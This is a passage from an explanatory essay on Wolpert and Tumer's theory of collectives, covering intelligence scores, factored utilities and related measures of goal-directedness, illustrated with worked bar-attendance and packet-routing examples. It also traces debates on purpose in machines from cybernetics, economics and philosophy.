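Wolpert and Tumer expect trouble at every step. The systems are large and noisy, parts break down, conditions change, and many devices are learning at once. If a model got the faults slightly wrong, its results could depend too much on which parts happened to be working. Working out the behaviour can be extremely hard even for much simpler models, and the final search is often impossible in practice. Wolpert later argued that real collectives are often so complicated that no usable model bears more than a "cursory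 similarity" to them.

Another reason to describe a device from outside is to get results that survive a change of learning algorithm. Suppose a designer replaces the bar agents' Boltzmann exploration with an ε-greedy rule. A detailed model of the bar would need new calculations throughout, because its probabilities came from the old rule. But an agent's choice of night affects this week's rewards only through attendance, so any conclusion about that effect still holds. The argument is weaker over many weeks, because the system's dynamics include the agents' learning, so a new algorithm can change how this week's choice affects later attendance.

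Wolpert and Tumer instead identify properties that a collective with high world utility would probably have, such as being factored, and then give the system those properties. This takes little modelling, but they admit that the last step, inferring high world utility from those properties, usually relies on an assumption rather than a proof.

An outside description can also cover systems that contain no programs. Wolpert's examples are human economies and spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms influence one another's magnetic directions, or spins, in conflicting ways. For example, if three spins can each point up or down and each matching pair adds 1 to the energy, the lowest possible energy is 1, because at least one pair must match.

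An analyst can define the world utility as minus the total energy, and each spin's personal utility as minus the energy of the two pairs it belongs to. If all three spins point up, flipping one cuts the energy of its own pairs from 2 to 0 and the total from 3 to 1. The two changes are always equal, because a flip doesn't affect the pair that the spin doesn't belong to. These personal utilities are therefore factored, although nothing in an atom represents a utility.

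Wolpert and Tumer suggest treating cells and ecosystems in a similar way, with organelles, genes or species as the components. They call this an "artificial" teleological perspective and accept that, strictly speaking, biological systems don't involve utility functions.

### Luck, skill and imaginary players

Suppose one bar agent attends the best night because its estimates are accurate, and another picks that night at random. Wolpert and Tumer would rate them equally. They consider it "specious" to ask whether a device did well through sophistication or "dumb luck", because they care only about the quality of its behaviour.

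This is reasonable for judging a history that has already happened. But the difference matters for predicting next week, since only the first agent is likely to do as well again. With a longer record, an observer could usually tell the two apart without looking inside them. If the same night were always best, an agent picking among the seven nights at random would choose it ten weeks in a row about once in 280 million attempts.

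Game theorists had already tried to describe players who are not perfectly rational. Wolpert and Tumer complain that most of this work starts by replacing the player with a simple machine, typically a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them by fixed rules. An automaton needs eight states to remember whether a bar was crowded in each of the last three weeks. The theorist assumes that the player does as well as a machine with a given number of states can, and uses that number to measure the player's ability.

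Critics object that real learners, especially humans, have little in common with these machines, and that the results probably depend on which machine the theorist picked. The imaginary player is also still perfectly rational within its limits.

The bar agents show how misleading a count of states can be. If an agent stores its seven estimates as 32-bit numbers, the estimates have about 10^67 possible combinations. By this measure the agent is far more capable than the eight-state automaton, although its algorithm is very primitive. Switching to 16-bit numbers would cut the count to about 5 × 10^33 but make little difference to the agent's choices.

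Wolpert and Tumer also criticise ε-equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. This criticism is less convincing, because the condition doesn't require a model of the player's inner workings. But the condition depends on the size of a gain, which is a drawback for them because their theory uses only the ranking of histories. Their intelligence score avoids both problems by counting how many of a device's possible states would have done no better.

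### The dispute over purpose in machines

Scientists and philosophers had argued about outside descriptions of machines more than fifty years earlier. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that was central to founding cybernetics, a new field that studied complex systems.

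In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) distinguished two ways of studying an object. The behaviouristic method examines the changes an object produces in its surroundings and how these depend on outside events. The functional method examines the object's internal structure. They preferred the first for classifying behaviour because it works equally well for machines and living things, which are very different inside.

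"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful by this definition, but a clock's is not, because its movement has no particular final condition, even though someone designed the clock for a purpose.

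Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that this definition was vague. They made it more precise for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal guides what it does next. The torpedo uses signals from the target to keep correcting its course. A snake probably can't correct its strike, because the strike is over before its nerves could carry a correction, but Rosenblueth and colleagues still counted it as purposeful.

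Their outside description also led to a hypothesis about the inside. A machine that chases a moving light can overshoot, correct too strongly, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, show a similar pattern when they lift a glass of water to their lips. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement.

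The philosopher Richard Taylor thought their definitions were far too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that even a motionless object would count as behaving if other things moved around it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes two more of Taylor's counterexamples, a roulette wheel with an added weight and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day. Both reach a definite final condition, so both would count as having purposes.

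The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's comments, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and a rejoinder by Taylor. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their earlier essay. They held to the behaviouristic method and, as Nahas quotes them, wanted purpose to be "recognizable from the nature of the act".

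Requiring feedback excludes the broken clock. A delayed torpedo still steers for its target, but a clock set back an hour has nothing in it to make up the difference so that it still stops at midnight. The broader definition can't exclude the clock this way, because it also covers behaviour that isn't corrected along the way, such as a snake's strike.

Nahas cites a further criticism from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. On this view, a torpedo serves the purposes of the people who fire it and has none of its own. Wolpert and Tumer's distinction is different because it depends on where a utility is and how the program uses it, not on who chose it. A utility that a designer installs in a router is therefore still the router's private utility.

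### The dispute over preferences in economics

Economists had a similar argument about people. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that would rely on their purchases and make no claims about how much satisfaction they feel. It mainly requires shoppers to be consistent. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, they should not buy B on another day when A costs no more. Economists later called this approach revealed preference. A utility function that fits a consistent shopper's purchases is much like a personal utility, since it summarises choices and need not correspond to anything in the shopper's head.

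Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a modern version in 2008, when some economists were turning to brain research. They argued that standard economic models predict choices and assume nothing about the brain, so findings about the brain can't refute them.

Amartya Sen had already objected in 1973 that people can act as if they had preferences other than their own. Two prisoners might each want the shortest sentence for themselves but refuse to betray the other because they follow a moral code. An economist who looked only at their choices would conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. In the terms of the 1999 theory, the utility that fits their behaviour differs from the one they privately hold.

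The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so choices alone cannot reveal preferences. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016) criticise behaviourism on broader grounds. They think economists can accept preferences and beliefs as real states of mind because their best theories need them, just as physicists accept electrons, which nobody sees directly. Observed choices would remain important evidence, but the theory would no longer be only about them.

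Wolpert and Tumer agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that a theory can serve its purpose without claims about what is inside. But their behaviourism is not quite the same, because they also want to change what is inside. Their practical advice is about which private utilities to install, and a designer can follow it by rewriting a router's code. An economist has no comparable way to change a shopper's preferences.

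### Dennett and McCarthy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between the two sides. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move could trace the electrical state of the computer or study how the program works. It is usually far easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will make a good move. Dennett called this third strategy the intentional stance. An analyst can choose whether to use it, but how well it predicts a system's behaviour is a matter of fact. If it predicts reliably, in his view the system really has beliefs and desires, even if no part of it corresponds to any one of them.

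*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, makes a related case. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot or about right. We don't need this description to understand a thermostat, because we know how it works. He thought such descriptions were most useful for machines whose structure we only partly know, where they can help people predict, repair or improve the machine. Unlike a strict behaviourist, he also considered a machine's internal structure when deciding which beliefs it has.

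Dennett and McCarthy both require more of a description than Wolpert and Tumer do. An analyst may assign a router a personal utility that its behaviour contradicts at every step, and their theorems will still hold for that router. By Dennett's or McCarthy's standard, such a utility would describe the router poorly, because it would not help anyone predict or understand what the router does.

### Behaviour in new situations

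A description that fits everything a device has done may fail when conditions change. In the example of router X, B always has a lower routing cost than A for X's own packet, so a router with a fixed rule to use B and a router that minimises its own costs both use B every time. An analyst could assign the own-cost utility to both. If A's cost then falls below B's, the cost-minimising router switches to A, but the fixed-rule router keeps using B.

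Wolpert and Tumer can reply that a personal utility ranks histories and was never a forecast, so after the change the first router does badly by that ranking. This reply protects the theorems but doesn't help a designer who needs to know what the routers will do. The theory's practical side also needs forecasts. Its advice about utilities is useful only if devices keep doing well by the ones they receive, so it assumes that their learning algorithms are competent. A fixed rule has no learning algorithm, so the behaviourist still needs to know one thing about the inside of a device, which is whether it adapts.

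Looking inside a device may not improve the forecast, however. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank customer called Lucie whose mortgage application fails because a neural network gives her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank can show her how the rest of the calculation uses the number, but not what it stands for.

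Cappelen and Dever argue that what a network's states mean depends partly on facts outside it. In their story, the same program could have judged people's political affiliation if its designers had trained it on different data. If they are right, even a complete record of a device's internal numbers might not reveal its utility, so critics of outside descriptions can't promise that looking inside the device would reveal it. This doesn't make outside descriptions any more reliable.

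### Choices and beliefs

Hausman's objection applies to routers too. If X sends its packet through A while Y's is at B, X may be trying to keep the total cost down. Or, as in the earlier case of out-of-date information, it may be minimising only its own cost and overestimating the cost at B. The choice is the same in both cases, so an observer can infer X's goal from it only if they already know what information X has.

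One reply is that beliefs and preferences can be inferred together from a large set of choices, though only under strong assumptions. Another is that many devices may be too simple to have beliefs but can still have goals. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett treats belief and desire as part of a broader theory of goals. In his account, the two concepts apply strongly to humans and apes and less strongly to monkeys, while some animals have only weaker analogues of them.

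Wolpert and Tumer avoid the question by judging a device on what happens, whatever the reason for its mistakes. But they also let an analyst compare the device's action with only the alternatives it "actively considers". To list these, the analyst needs to know something about how the device makes decisions, so this version of the measure is not purely behaviourist.

### Goals and side effects

Most actions have several effects, and an observer may pick out the wrong one as the goal. Powers (1978), in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that a living control system can be organised only around the effects that reach its own inputs. Powers wrote that its behaviour is "not a show put on for the benefit of an observer". An observer might notice a striking effect that the system can't detect.

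Suppose sending a packet through B produces more heat than sending it through A. A router that always uses B could then be minimising the cost of its packets or maximising heat, and both descriptions fit equally well. If the router has no information about heat, Powers's argument rules out the second description. But the observer has to know the router's inputs to use that argument.

*Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980) examines a behaviourist test for purpose proposed by the psychologist Edward Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper. They held that an agent acts with a given purpose if and only if it persists until it achieves that purpose and is "docile" with respect to it. An agent persists if it keeps trying different responses when the first one fails, and is docile, roughly, if it can learn which responses work.

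An engineer could apply this idea to the router by changing the equipment so that A produces more heat than B, without changing the costs. A router trying to maximise heat would try A and switch to it. If the router keeps using B, heat was probably a side effect. Low cost may not be the goal either, because a router with a fixed rule would also keep using B. The engineer would also have to change the costs to find out whether the router is minimising cost or following a fixed rule.

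The test is harder to apply when the goal is missing. Nahas recounts the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's example of someone hunting for a pin that is not there. The search never reaches its goal, so an observer has to infer what would have ended it. Tolman at first tried to identify purpose with behaviour itself. A student, Zing-Yang Kuo, objected that Tolman was inferring purpose. Tolman agreed, but argued that the inference was still objective.

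Which effect is the goal often makes no difference to Wolpert and Tumer's theorems. If heat and low cost rank all of a router's possible states in the same order, either both utilities are factored or neither is. The distinction starts to matter when the two rankings differ.

### What each side would count as evidence

A thought experiment by the philosopher and psychologist Edwin Holt, which Nahas describes, shows how much the positions differ. Holt imagined a swimming creature with one light-sensitive spot and a fin on the opposite side. When light hits the spot, the fin flaps, and the creature turns in circles. With a second spot and a second fin, each reflex corrects the other, and the creature swims towards the light.

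For Rosenblueth and colleagues, the creature's corrections would be enough to show that its purpose is to reach the light, because the light guides its movement. They would not need to dissect it. A strict follower of revealed preference would ask only whether its choices are consistent. Neither view leaves a further question about whether the goal is really the creature's own.

Wolpert and Tumer could assign the creature a personal utility, such as minus its distance from the light, without any evidence. To say it has a private utility, they would need to find one represented in its state, and its two reflexes don't represent one. A router would have a private utility if its program called a stored routine to rate its options, even if its information was so poor that it usually picked the wrong option.

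Dennett would accept successful prediction as grounds for attributing a goal, provided the goal explains more than a simple account of the mechanism would. For this creature, the wiring is about as easy to follow as the goal. McCarthy would consider both the wiring and how useful the description is. Dietrich and List would accept a hidden preference if the best theory of the creature's behaviour needed one, and their view allows evidence about its nerves to help decide.

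Nahas holds that a goal must belong to an agent, and that agents are systems that pursue a way of life, as organisms do when they grow, feed and reproduce. Neither the router's code nor its behaviour could meet this condition. By this standard, a router's utility routine is evidence of what its designers want, however well the router carries it out.

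## Scoring behaviour against a utility without looking inside

To state their theorems without private utilities, Wolpert and Tumer need to measure how well a device has done by any utility an analyst might assign to it. They compare what the device did with what it could have done in the same circumstances. The utility's raw value is unsuitable because only the order of the values means anything, and because it would penalise a device for things outside its control. For example, if the other agents have packed the bar every night of the week, even the best choice of night gives an agent very little utility. Game theorists call the best option in given circumstances a "best response", and the comparison extends this idea to options that fall short of the best.

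### The intelligence score

A device's intelligence score is the fraction of its possible states that would give a utility no higher than its actual state does, all else fixed. Suppose the other bar agents have picked their nights for the week, and the seven nights would give the one remaining agent utilities of 2, 5, 5, 1, 0, 3 and 4. The agent picks the last night, which gives 4. Five of the seven nights, including that one, give 4 or less, so its score is 5/7, or about 0.71. Either night worth 5 would have scored 1, and the night worth 0 would have scored 1/7. Picking a night at random would score 0.59 on average, so 0.71 is only a little better than chance.

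Equation 1 of the 1999 paper gives the general definition. For a device η, a utility U and a worldline ζ, with the choice at time 0, it amounts to:

ε(ζ) = ∫ dμ(ζ′₀) × δ(others′₀ − others₀) × Θ[U(ζ) − U(past • C(ζ′₀))]

The parts work as follows:

- ζ′₀ is an alternative state of the whole system at time 0. The factor δ, a Dirac delta function, removes every alternative in which anything other than η differs from how it actually was. In the bar, this keeps the other 167 agents on the nights they picked.
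- C(ζ′₀) is the future that the system's dynamics produce from the alternative state. The dot joins this future to the actual past, which makes a complete worldline that U can rate.
- Θ is 1 if the actual worldline has at least as high a utility as the alternative one, and 0 otherwise. Ties therefore count in the device's favour.
- dμ is the weight of each alternative. The weights add up to 1, and the integral adds up the weights of all the alternatives that would have done no better.

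In the example, each night has a weight of 1/7, and the values of Θ for the seven nights are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

Joining a new future to the old past can produce a history that the system's laws rule out. For instance, the agent's past rewards may have made it certain to pick the last night, so it could not have picked another. Wolpert and Tumer accept this. They have in mind a device whose internal settings had been slightly different all along, without affecting anything the utility depends on until time 0. Leaving the past unchanged gives the same result as changing those settings, and it lets the definition also cover devices that have no identifiable settings.

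Applying an increasing function to the utility doesn't change the score. If each night paid 10 to the power of its original payment, the agent's pick would pay 10,000 and the best nights 100,000, but five of the seven nights would still pay no more than its pick. But the score doesn't measure how far a choice falls short of the best one. A router that uses the second-best of seven routes scores 6/7 whether the best route would have saved a millisecond or an hour.

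Wolpert and Tumer state, without proof, that any way of standardising utilities that has this property and certain other simple ones must be an integral of this kind. Wolpert's later theory, from 2003, requires a score to meet only two conditions. The score must depend only on which alternatives are better than, worse than or equal to the actual one. It must also rank the device's options in the same order as the utility does in a given set of circumstances. The fraction meets both conditions, but so does its square, which turns 5/7 into 25/49. The conditions therefore determine which of two picks scores higher, but not by how much.

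A device can score below 1 even when it makes the best choice given the information it has. Suppose router X is trying to minimise the total cost but can't observe router Y's choice, and Y uses B 40% of the time. Always using B gives an average total cost of 4.2, while always using A gives 5.6, so X should always use B. But when Y also uses B, A would have given a lower total cost, and X scores 1/2.

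### Equilibria and the choice of alternatives

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own move. If the alternatives include every action open to each device, a Nash equilibrium is a point where every device scores 1 by its own personal utility. The two routers show this when each has its own-cost utility as its personal utility:

| X uses | Y uses | Cost to X | Cost to Y | X's score | Y's score |
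|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A | C | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium. Classical game theory assumes that players are fully rational, so it would consider only that row, but the scores also describe the other rows. Wolpert and Tumer add that many theorems about rational players also hold for players with fixed scores below 1, once the analyst redefines the players' utilities.

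Not every combination of scores is possible, however. Suppose two agents each pick one of two nights, and both have a utility of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The first agent can't do as well as possible while the second does as badly as possible, because that would require them both to meet and not to meet. Wolpert gives a similar example with continuous choices. An analyst therefore can't treat a device's score as a fixed trait and set it independently of everyone else's.

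A system can do badly even when all its members have high scores. Wolpert and Tumer imagine a motorway without entry signals where all the drivers wait to join as if there were signals. Traffic flows better than usual, but the drivers' scores are lower, because each of them could save time by not waiting.

The score also depends on which alternatives the analyst counts. When every device scores 1, Wolpert and Tumer call the result an "effective Nash equilibrium" if the analyst counts only the actions each device "actively considers", and a "local Nash equilibrium" if the analyst counts only tiny changes to what each device did. The bar agent's score rises from 5/7 to 1 if the analyst counts only the nights it considered and these exclude the two worth 5. It also rises to 1 if the analyst compares its pick only with the night before, which is worth 3.

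Counting states can also give a different answer from counting actions. A router's state includes every bit in its memory, and most patterns of bits would not be a working program. If every pattern has the same weight, even a mediocre routing program will score close to 1, because almost all the others crash. If the analyst counts only the router's possible actions, the same program might score 1/2.

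### High scores as evidence of a goal

Wolpert and Tumer reason that if a competent device is trying to increase U, its score for U should be close to 1. But a score close to 1 doesn't imply that the device is trying to increase U, as two kinds of utility show.

Two kinds of utility can give any device a score of 1. The first is a constant utility, which gives every worldline the same value, such as 7, so all the alternatives tie. The second is constructed to fit the device's behaviour, giving 1 to exactly what the device did and 0 to everything else. With either kind, a broken router can score as well as a working one.

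Counting ties against the device would solve the problem of the constant utility by giving it a score of 0. But an agent that picked one of the two nights worth 5 would score only 5/7, although it could not have done better, and a Nash equilibrium would no longer be a point where every score is 1. The change also wouldn't help with the made-to-measure utility, which would score 6/7, the highest score possible because the agent's actual pick always ties with itself.

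A device can also score highly by luck for a utility it isn't pursuing. Suppose the night that gives the bar agent a payment of 4 also has the best music of the week. The agent then scores 5/7 by its own payments and 1 by the quality of the music, although it has no information about music.

An analyst who tries enough utilities will almost certainly find one like this. Suppose the analyst tries twenty, each of which ranks the seven nights without ties and has nothing to do with the agent or the other candidates. Each has a one in seven chance of ranking the agent's pick first, so the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If the analyst watches for five weeks, the chance that at least one candidate ranks the agent's pick first in all five falls to about 0.1%.

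Observing the agent for longer doesn't remove the trivial cases, though. The constant utility gives a score of 1 every week, and the made-to-measure utility can list all the agent's picks so far. To exclude them, an analyst needs a reason to reject some utilities that fit perfectly.

### Optimisation power

Nine years later, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts with a ranking of possible outcomes and finds the share that are at least as good as the actual one. Optimisation power is the logarithm, to base 2, of 1 divided by this share, so each halving of the share adds one bit. In the bar example, three of the seven nights give the agent 4 or more, so its optimisation power is log₂(7/3), or about 1.2 bits.

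| Utility | Intelligence score | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's payments | 5/7 | 1.2 bits |
| A constant | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 for the actual pick, 0 for the rest | 1 | 2.8 bits |

Ties count against the agent here, so a constant utility gives 0 bits. But the made-to-measure utility gives 2.8 bits, the most any utility could give for a choice among seven nights.

The logarithm also makes very good results easier to compare. An outcome in the top millionth has about 20 bits and one in the top trillionth about 40, while their intelligence scores would both be almost exactly 1. The two measures usually also count different things, since Wolpert and Tumer vary only one device's state, whereas Yudkowsky considers the whole space of outcomes.

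Yudkowsky recognised the problem of made-to-measure preferences. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string of heads and tails, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? He proposed treating a claim about a mind as part of a message that describes what happens. Stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is lengthens the message, so the claim is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than it adds.

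A preference for exactly one string of 30 flips gives 30 bits of optimisation power, but it takes about 30 bits to say which string it is, so subtracting the description length leaves about zero. In the bar example, suppose an agent picks the night with the highest reward every week, and there is always just one such night. Each pick is worth 2.8 bits. A utility that lists the picks takes as many bits to state as it gives in optimisation power, however long the list gets. A general rule such as "the night with the highest reward" might take 20 bits to state. After ten weeks it has given 28 bits of optimisation power, a net score of 8 bits, and after a hundred weeks the net score is about 260 bits.

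For Yudkowsky, a saving isn't enough to show a goal if a better description doesn't mention goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, without adding that it wants to. By this standard, a router that sends every packet through B follows a fixed rule and has no goal, even if B is always the best choice.

One reader of the post objected that a result that would be unlikely without optimisation isn't always evidence of optimisation. Suppose we know that any optimiser in a given place would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome with 10 bits is then evidence that there is no optimiser, although chance alone would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 attempts. The objection applies equally to the intelligence score. To judge whether a device is pursuing the goal, we need to know how likely the result is with and without such a device, and neither measure includes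 both probabilities.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, builds the penalty for complicated utilities into the measure itself. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023) gives a version that assumes the device's beliefs are known:

g₀(π) = max over U of [K(π*) − K(U)]

Here π is the device's policy, K is Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something), and π* is the simplest policy that scores at least as well as π on the utility U. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, a value that the utilities may approach without reaching. The measure is high if some utility is short to state but only complicated policies score as well on it as the device does.

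This removes both trivial cases. With a constant utility, every policy does equally well, so π* is about the simplest possible policy, and the difference is roughly zero or less. A utility built to fit the policy has to contain a description of it, so K(U) is about as large as K(π). The simplest policy that does as well as π can't be more complicated than π, so the difference is again roughly zero or less.

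The full measure also considers different beliefs the device might have, and subtracts their complexity too. Otherwise an analyst could make almost any behaviour look sensible by assuming, for example, that the device believes going to the bar on any other night would end in disaster.

The penalty works less well for simple devices. A policy's goal-directed intelligence can't exceed its complexity by more than a small constant. For example, a table with 16 four-bit entries completely describes an eight-state automaton that observes whether the bar was crowded and then either goes or stays home, so the automaton's goal-directed intelligence is at most about 64 bits. But Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and switching languages could easily change the result by more than 64 bits. Kosoy says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function "to a rock". The same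 applies to the fixed-rule router, and probably to the bar agents, whose whole learning rule takes a few lines.

A reader's comment on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* raises the separate concern that some very goal-directed programs might score low on the measure because explicit methods of optimisation are often simple. For example, a chess program that searched every possible continuation to the end of the game could be short and still play perfectly. It would take an extremely long time to choose a move, but this version of the measure doesn't account for running time.

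Even for complicated devices, the best utility might not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two utilities, they must be nearly equivalent, meaning that around any history one is a rescaled version of the other. According to a later note, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

A complexity penalty thus excludes the trivial utilities when the behaviour is complicated enough and the record is long enough. It doesn't show which utility is in the device. If a router's private utility were a long table of delays, a short formula that fitted its behaviour equally well would win, although nothing in the router corresponds to it. (Analysts can also limit the candidates in advance, an option in the measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, fit to behaviour.)

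### Factored utilities and Theorem 1

The trivial cases don't undermine Wolpert and Tumer's theorems, which are about how a personal utility must relate to world utility for devices with high scores to help the whole system.

One natural requirement is that a change must not lower world utility if it leaves every device at least as well off by its personal utility. Wolpert and Tumer call this "weak triviality" and reject it, using road traffic as a counterexample. If each driver's utility is how quickly they arrive, and world utility is the sum of these utilities, the requirement holds automatically, yet rush-hour traffic still jams. Each driver controls only one car, so nothing leads the drivers to make the changes that would benefit them all.

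Factoredness therefore concerns changes to one device at a time. Let ζ be the actual worldline, and let ζ′ be any worldline that has the same past and differs at time 0 only in the state of device η. Equation 4 of the paper requires that, for every such ζ′,

sgn[g(ζ) − g(ζ′)] = sgn[G(ζ) − G(ζ′)]

where g is the device's personal utility, G is world utility, and sgn is 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative ones. Ties matter too, so a change that leaves one utility the same must also leave the other the same. The system is factored if the equation holds for every device.

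The equal-split rule for the bar fails this test. In the best arrangement for a single week, six nights have six agents each and the other 132 agents crowd into the seventh. If one agent leaves the crowd for a quieter night, its reward rises from almost nothing to exp(−7/6), or about 0.31. But that night now has seven agents, one more than the ideal number, so the world reward falls from 13.24 to 13.22.

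Theorem 1 describes all the personal utilities that pass. A system is factored at every possible worldline if and only if each device's personal utility has the form

g(ζ) = Φ(past, others₀, G(ζ))

where others₀ is the state of everything else at time 0, and Φ increases with G.

We can prove one direction by changing only η and keeping the past and the other devices fixed. The first two arguments of Φ then stay the same, so g can change only through G, and it rises exactly when G does.

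For the other direction, suppose the system is factored, and take two states of η that lead to the same value of G. By equation 4, they must also lead to the same value of g. So g is a function of only the past, the other devices' states and G, and by equation 4 again, it must increase with G.

The original theorem requires Φ to have a positive slope, which is slightly too strict. If g is the cube of G, for example, the system is factored even though the slope is zero where G is zero. Wolpert corrected this in 2003 by requiring only that g be a strictly increasing function of G in each set of circumstances.

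A factored utility can still rank complete histories very differently from world utility. In the router network, suppose an analyst takes the total-cost utility and adds 10 whenever Y uses B:

| Y uses | X uses | World utility | World utility plus 10 if Y uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | −5 | 5 |
| B | B | −6 | 4 |
| C | A | −6 | −6 |
| C | B | −3 | −3 |

World utility is highest in the last row, and the new utility is highest in the first. But X can't change what Y does, and for each choice Y might make, the two utilities rank X's options the same way. The new utility is therefore factored for X. Subtracting from world utility a quantity that depends only on the rest of the system also gives a factored utility. The wonderful life utility that Wolpert and Tumer recommend to designers has this form.

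The theorem also lets a designer find factored utilities without knowing how the system behaves. If g has the required form for every conceivable worldline, the system is factored whatever its dynamics are. The simplest case is a "team game", in which every device's personal utility is G itself.

### Equation 5 and what follows from it

In a factored system, a device has the same intelligence score by its personal utility as by world utility. This is equation 5:

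ε(η, g) = ε(η, G)

This follows almost directly from the definitions. A score is the share of alternatives that would have done no better. If g and G always rise and fall together as η's state changes, the alternatives that do no better by g are exactly those that do no better by G, so the two scores are equal. In the router table, X scores 1 by both utilities in the first and last rows, and 1/2 by both in the middle two.

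In a system that isn't factored, the scores can differ widely. An agent in the crowd of 132 scores 1 by world utility, because leaving would make the week worse, but 1/7 by the equal-split rule, because it would earn more on any other night.

Wolpert and Tumer give the example of an ordinary computer whose state includes the program it is running. If the computer's personal utility is factored, a program that scores better than most others on that utility also scores better than most on world utility. A designer can therefore look for a program that serves the whole system by looking for one that scores well on the personal utility.

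In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari use equation 5 as the definition of a factored system. They also explain that if every device scores 1 by world utility, changing any single device could not raise G, but changing several at once might.

The two routers can get stuck in this way when both have the total-cost utility. If X uses A and Y uses B, the total cost is 5. The total rises to 6 if X alone switches to B or if Y alone switches to C, so both routers score 1, even though the total would fall to 3 if both switched. With their own-cost utilities, which aren't factored, the only equilibrium is the arrangement with a total cost of 3.

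To help systems escape such positions, Wolpert and colleagues combined learning agents with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to find a better one later. They tested it on packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, with a separate agent choosing the bin for each item. With one kind of factored utility, 72% of runs ended within one bin of the best result, compared with 64% for the same agents without annealing.

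A move that raises one device's factored utility can also lower the personal utilities of other devices. Suppose a bar agent whose personal utility is G moves from the crowd to a night with three other agents, whose personal utilities are their own rewards. The world reward rises by about 0.23, but under the equal-split rule the reward of each of the three falls from 0.61 to 0.51.

Few real systems are perfectly factored, so Wolpert suggests several ways to measure how close a system comes. One is the probability that a random change to a device moves its personal utility and the world utility in the same direction. If Y uses B 40% of the time, this probability is 60% for X's own-cost utility, because switching between A and B moves both utilities in the same direction only when Y uses C.

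None of these results depends on private utilities, so they hold even if the system is factored only for personal utilities that differ from the private ones. Suppose X's private utility is the own-cost utility, its personal utility is the total-cost utility, and both packets go through B. X then scores 1 by its private utility, which its program is trying to increase, but only 1/2 by its personal utility. Equation 5 applies to the personal-utility score, so X's score by world utility is also 1/2.

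## When a personal utility can be treated as the device's own

Equation 5 implies that a device that scores highly on a factored personal utility also scores highly on world utility, but it doesn't show how a designer can get that high score. Wolpert and Tumer usually do so by deploying the personal utility. They then describe a capable device interchangeably as "pursuing private utility U" and as having a high intelligence score for personal utility U.

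### What deployment requires

In principle, the designer could search through all programs and all personal utilities for a pair in which the utility is factored and few other programs would score better on it. Wolpert and Tumer narrow this search by considering only reinforcement learners that read their utility from stored bits, and writing the personal utility into those bits. The designer then only has to choose a function, as long as the learning algorithm is "good enough" to do well on it.

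A personal utility can be treated as the device's own if three conditions hold. First, the device must have a place for a utility, which a router with a fixed rule lacks. Second, the designer must put the personal utility there. If an analyst merely assigns router X the total-cost utility, the router's code still contains the own-cost utility. (Training a neural network on a reward doesn't meet this condition, since the network may learn another goal.) Third, the device must score highly on the utility it receives. A router with the right code but badly out-of-date information could still send its packets the wrong way.

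Wolpert and colleagues use a strong form of the last condition, assuming that the learner can get close to the largest possible value of any private utility in its state. Practical learners can't do this for every function, so the designer has to look for functions that the particular learner can maximise easily.

Software designers have more freedom here than governments do. Wolpert and Tumer point out that an artificial agent starts with no "organic" utility, whereas a law can only add incentives to goals people already have. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, give the example of rules against insider trading. A trade that once made someone richer while hurting the economy may now lead to prosecution. If f₁ is the trader's original utility and f₂ is the incentive, we can say the trader's utility is now f₁ + f₂, or that it is still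 f₁ but the trader faces an incentive. Tumer and Agogino consider this choice purely semantic.

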